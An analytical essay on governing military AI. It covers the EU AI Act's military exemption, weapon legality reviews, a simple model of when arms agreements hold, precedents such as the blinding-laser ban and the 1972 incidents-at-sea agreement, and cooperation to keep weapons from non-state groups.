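The EU AI Act exempts military AI because member states kept legal responsibility for national security. The exemption is limited to AI used "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes. A company that sells one general-purpose model to hospitals and to an army must still meet the Act's rules for the hospitals' version, and the army may benefit from some of the same tests. The Act does not cover a version that the army adapts to choose targets.

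The laws of war still apply to weapons that use AI, so armed forces must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm and take feasible precautions. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions also requires its members to review whether each new weapon is lawful. But each state reviews its own weapons and few publish the results, so rivals learn almost nothing from these reviews. Foreign governments also can't demand documents about a targeting system, as a regulator can from a company that sells a hiring program.

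### Whether agreement can hold

Suppose a state gains *G* by secretly breaking an agreement, its rival detects the violation with probability *p*, and being caught costs the state *L*, because the rival then drops its own restraint. Keeping the agreement pays if

*pL* > *G*.

If *L* is 10 and *G* is 2, the chance of detection must exceed 20%. Nobody can measure these quantities for a real treaty, but they help separate the arguments.

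People who expect agreements to fail point to a low *p* and a high *G*. An army could turn a remotely piloted drone into an autonomous one overnight by loading new software, and the autonomous drone could be far more useful in a war with heavy jamming. Governments that believe they are in a race have a further reason not to sign. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) argues that this belief reduces international coordination to non-binding declarations of principle, which fairly describes the REAIM documents.

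Abiri thinks the AI race makes little sense because leads disappear quickly. He cites a performance gap between American and Chinese models that fell from nine to two percent in thirteen months. If a lead lasts only months, a country gives up less by slowing down. But short leads also make a treaty between two leading countries harder to keep, because other states and companies can soon catch up with both. And even a short lead may benefit an army that quickly puts a new model into its weapons.

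Narrow bans can succeed where states have little to gain from the banned weapon. In 1995 members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons banned lasers designed to blind people permanently, before any army had used them widely. The ban has held without inspections, but blinding lasers were never very useful, and armies could keep their laser rangefinders. The International Committee of the Red Cross now wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, but these may be valuable to any army short of soldiers. The understanding between the United States and China that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons is closer to the laser case, since neither country has much to gain from letting a machine start a nuclear war.

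When unlimited competition is too hard to stop, Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states manage behaviour instead of capabilities. Other states can often see what a weapon does without inspecting its code, but they can respond only after the damage is done.

An incident channel applies the same idea and requires even less trust. When American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship because of a chatbot's mistake, a call between the two governments might have exposed the error sooner. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules for encounters at sea, and their navies kept meeting to discuss incidents through some of the worst years of the Cold War. But a channel only works if both sides answer, and China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart in February 2023, after US forces shot down a Chinese balloon.

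Rivals also share an interest in keeping weapons from terrorists and criminals. Before the November conference, the UN human rights office warned that autonomous weapons aimed at people could become easier for such groups to get. The Security Council, including the United States, Russia and China, set a precedent in 2004 when it unanimously adopted Resolution 1540. The resolution requires every state to pass and enforce laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from non-state groups.

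States' interest in keeping weapons from armed groups has limits. Iran has armed the Houthis for years, and it would lose an ally if it promised to keep guided weapons from every armed group. Biological weapons are a better subject for agreement, because an epidemic started by a terrorist could spread to the country that had helped him. States could agree to make DNA suppliers screen their orders, which would not require opening military laboratories to foreign inspectors. Each state would benefit from its own screening even if a rival cheated.
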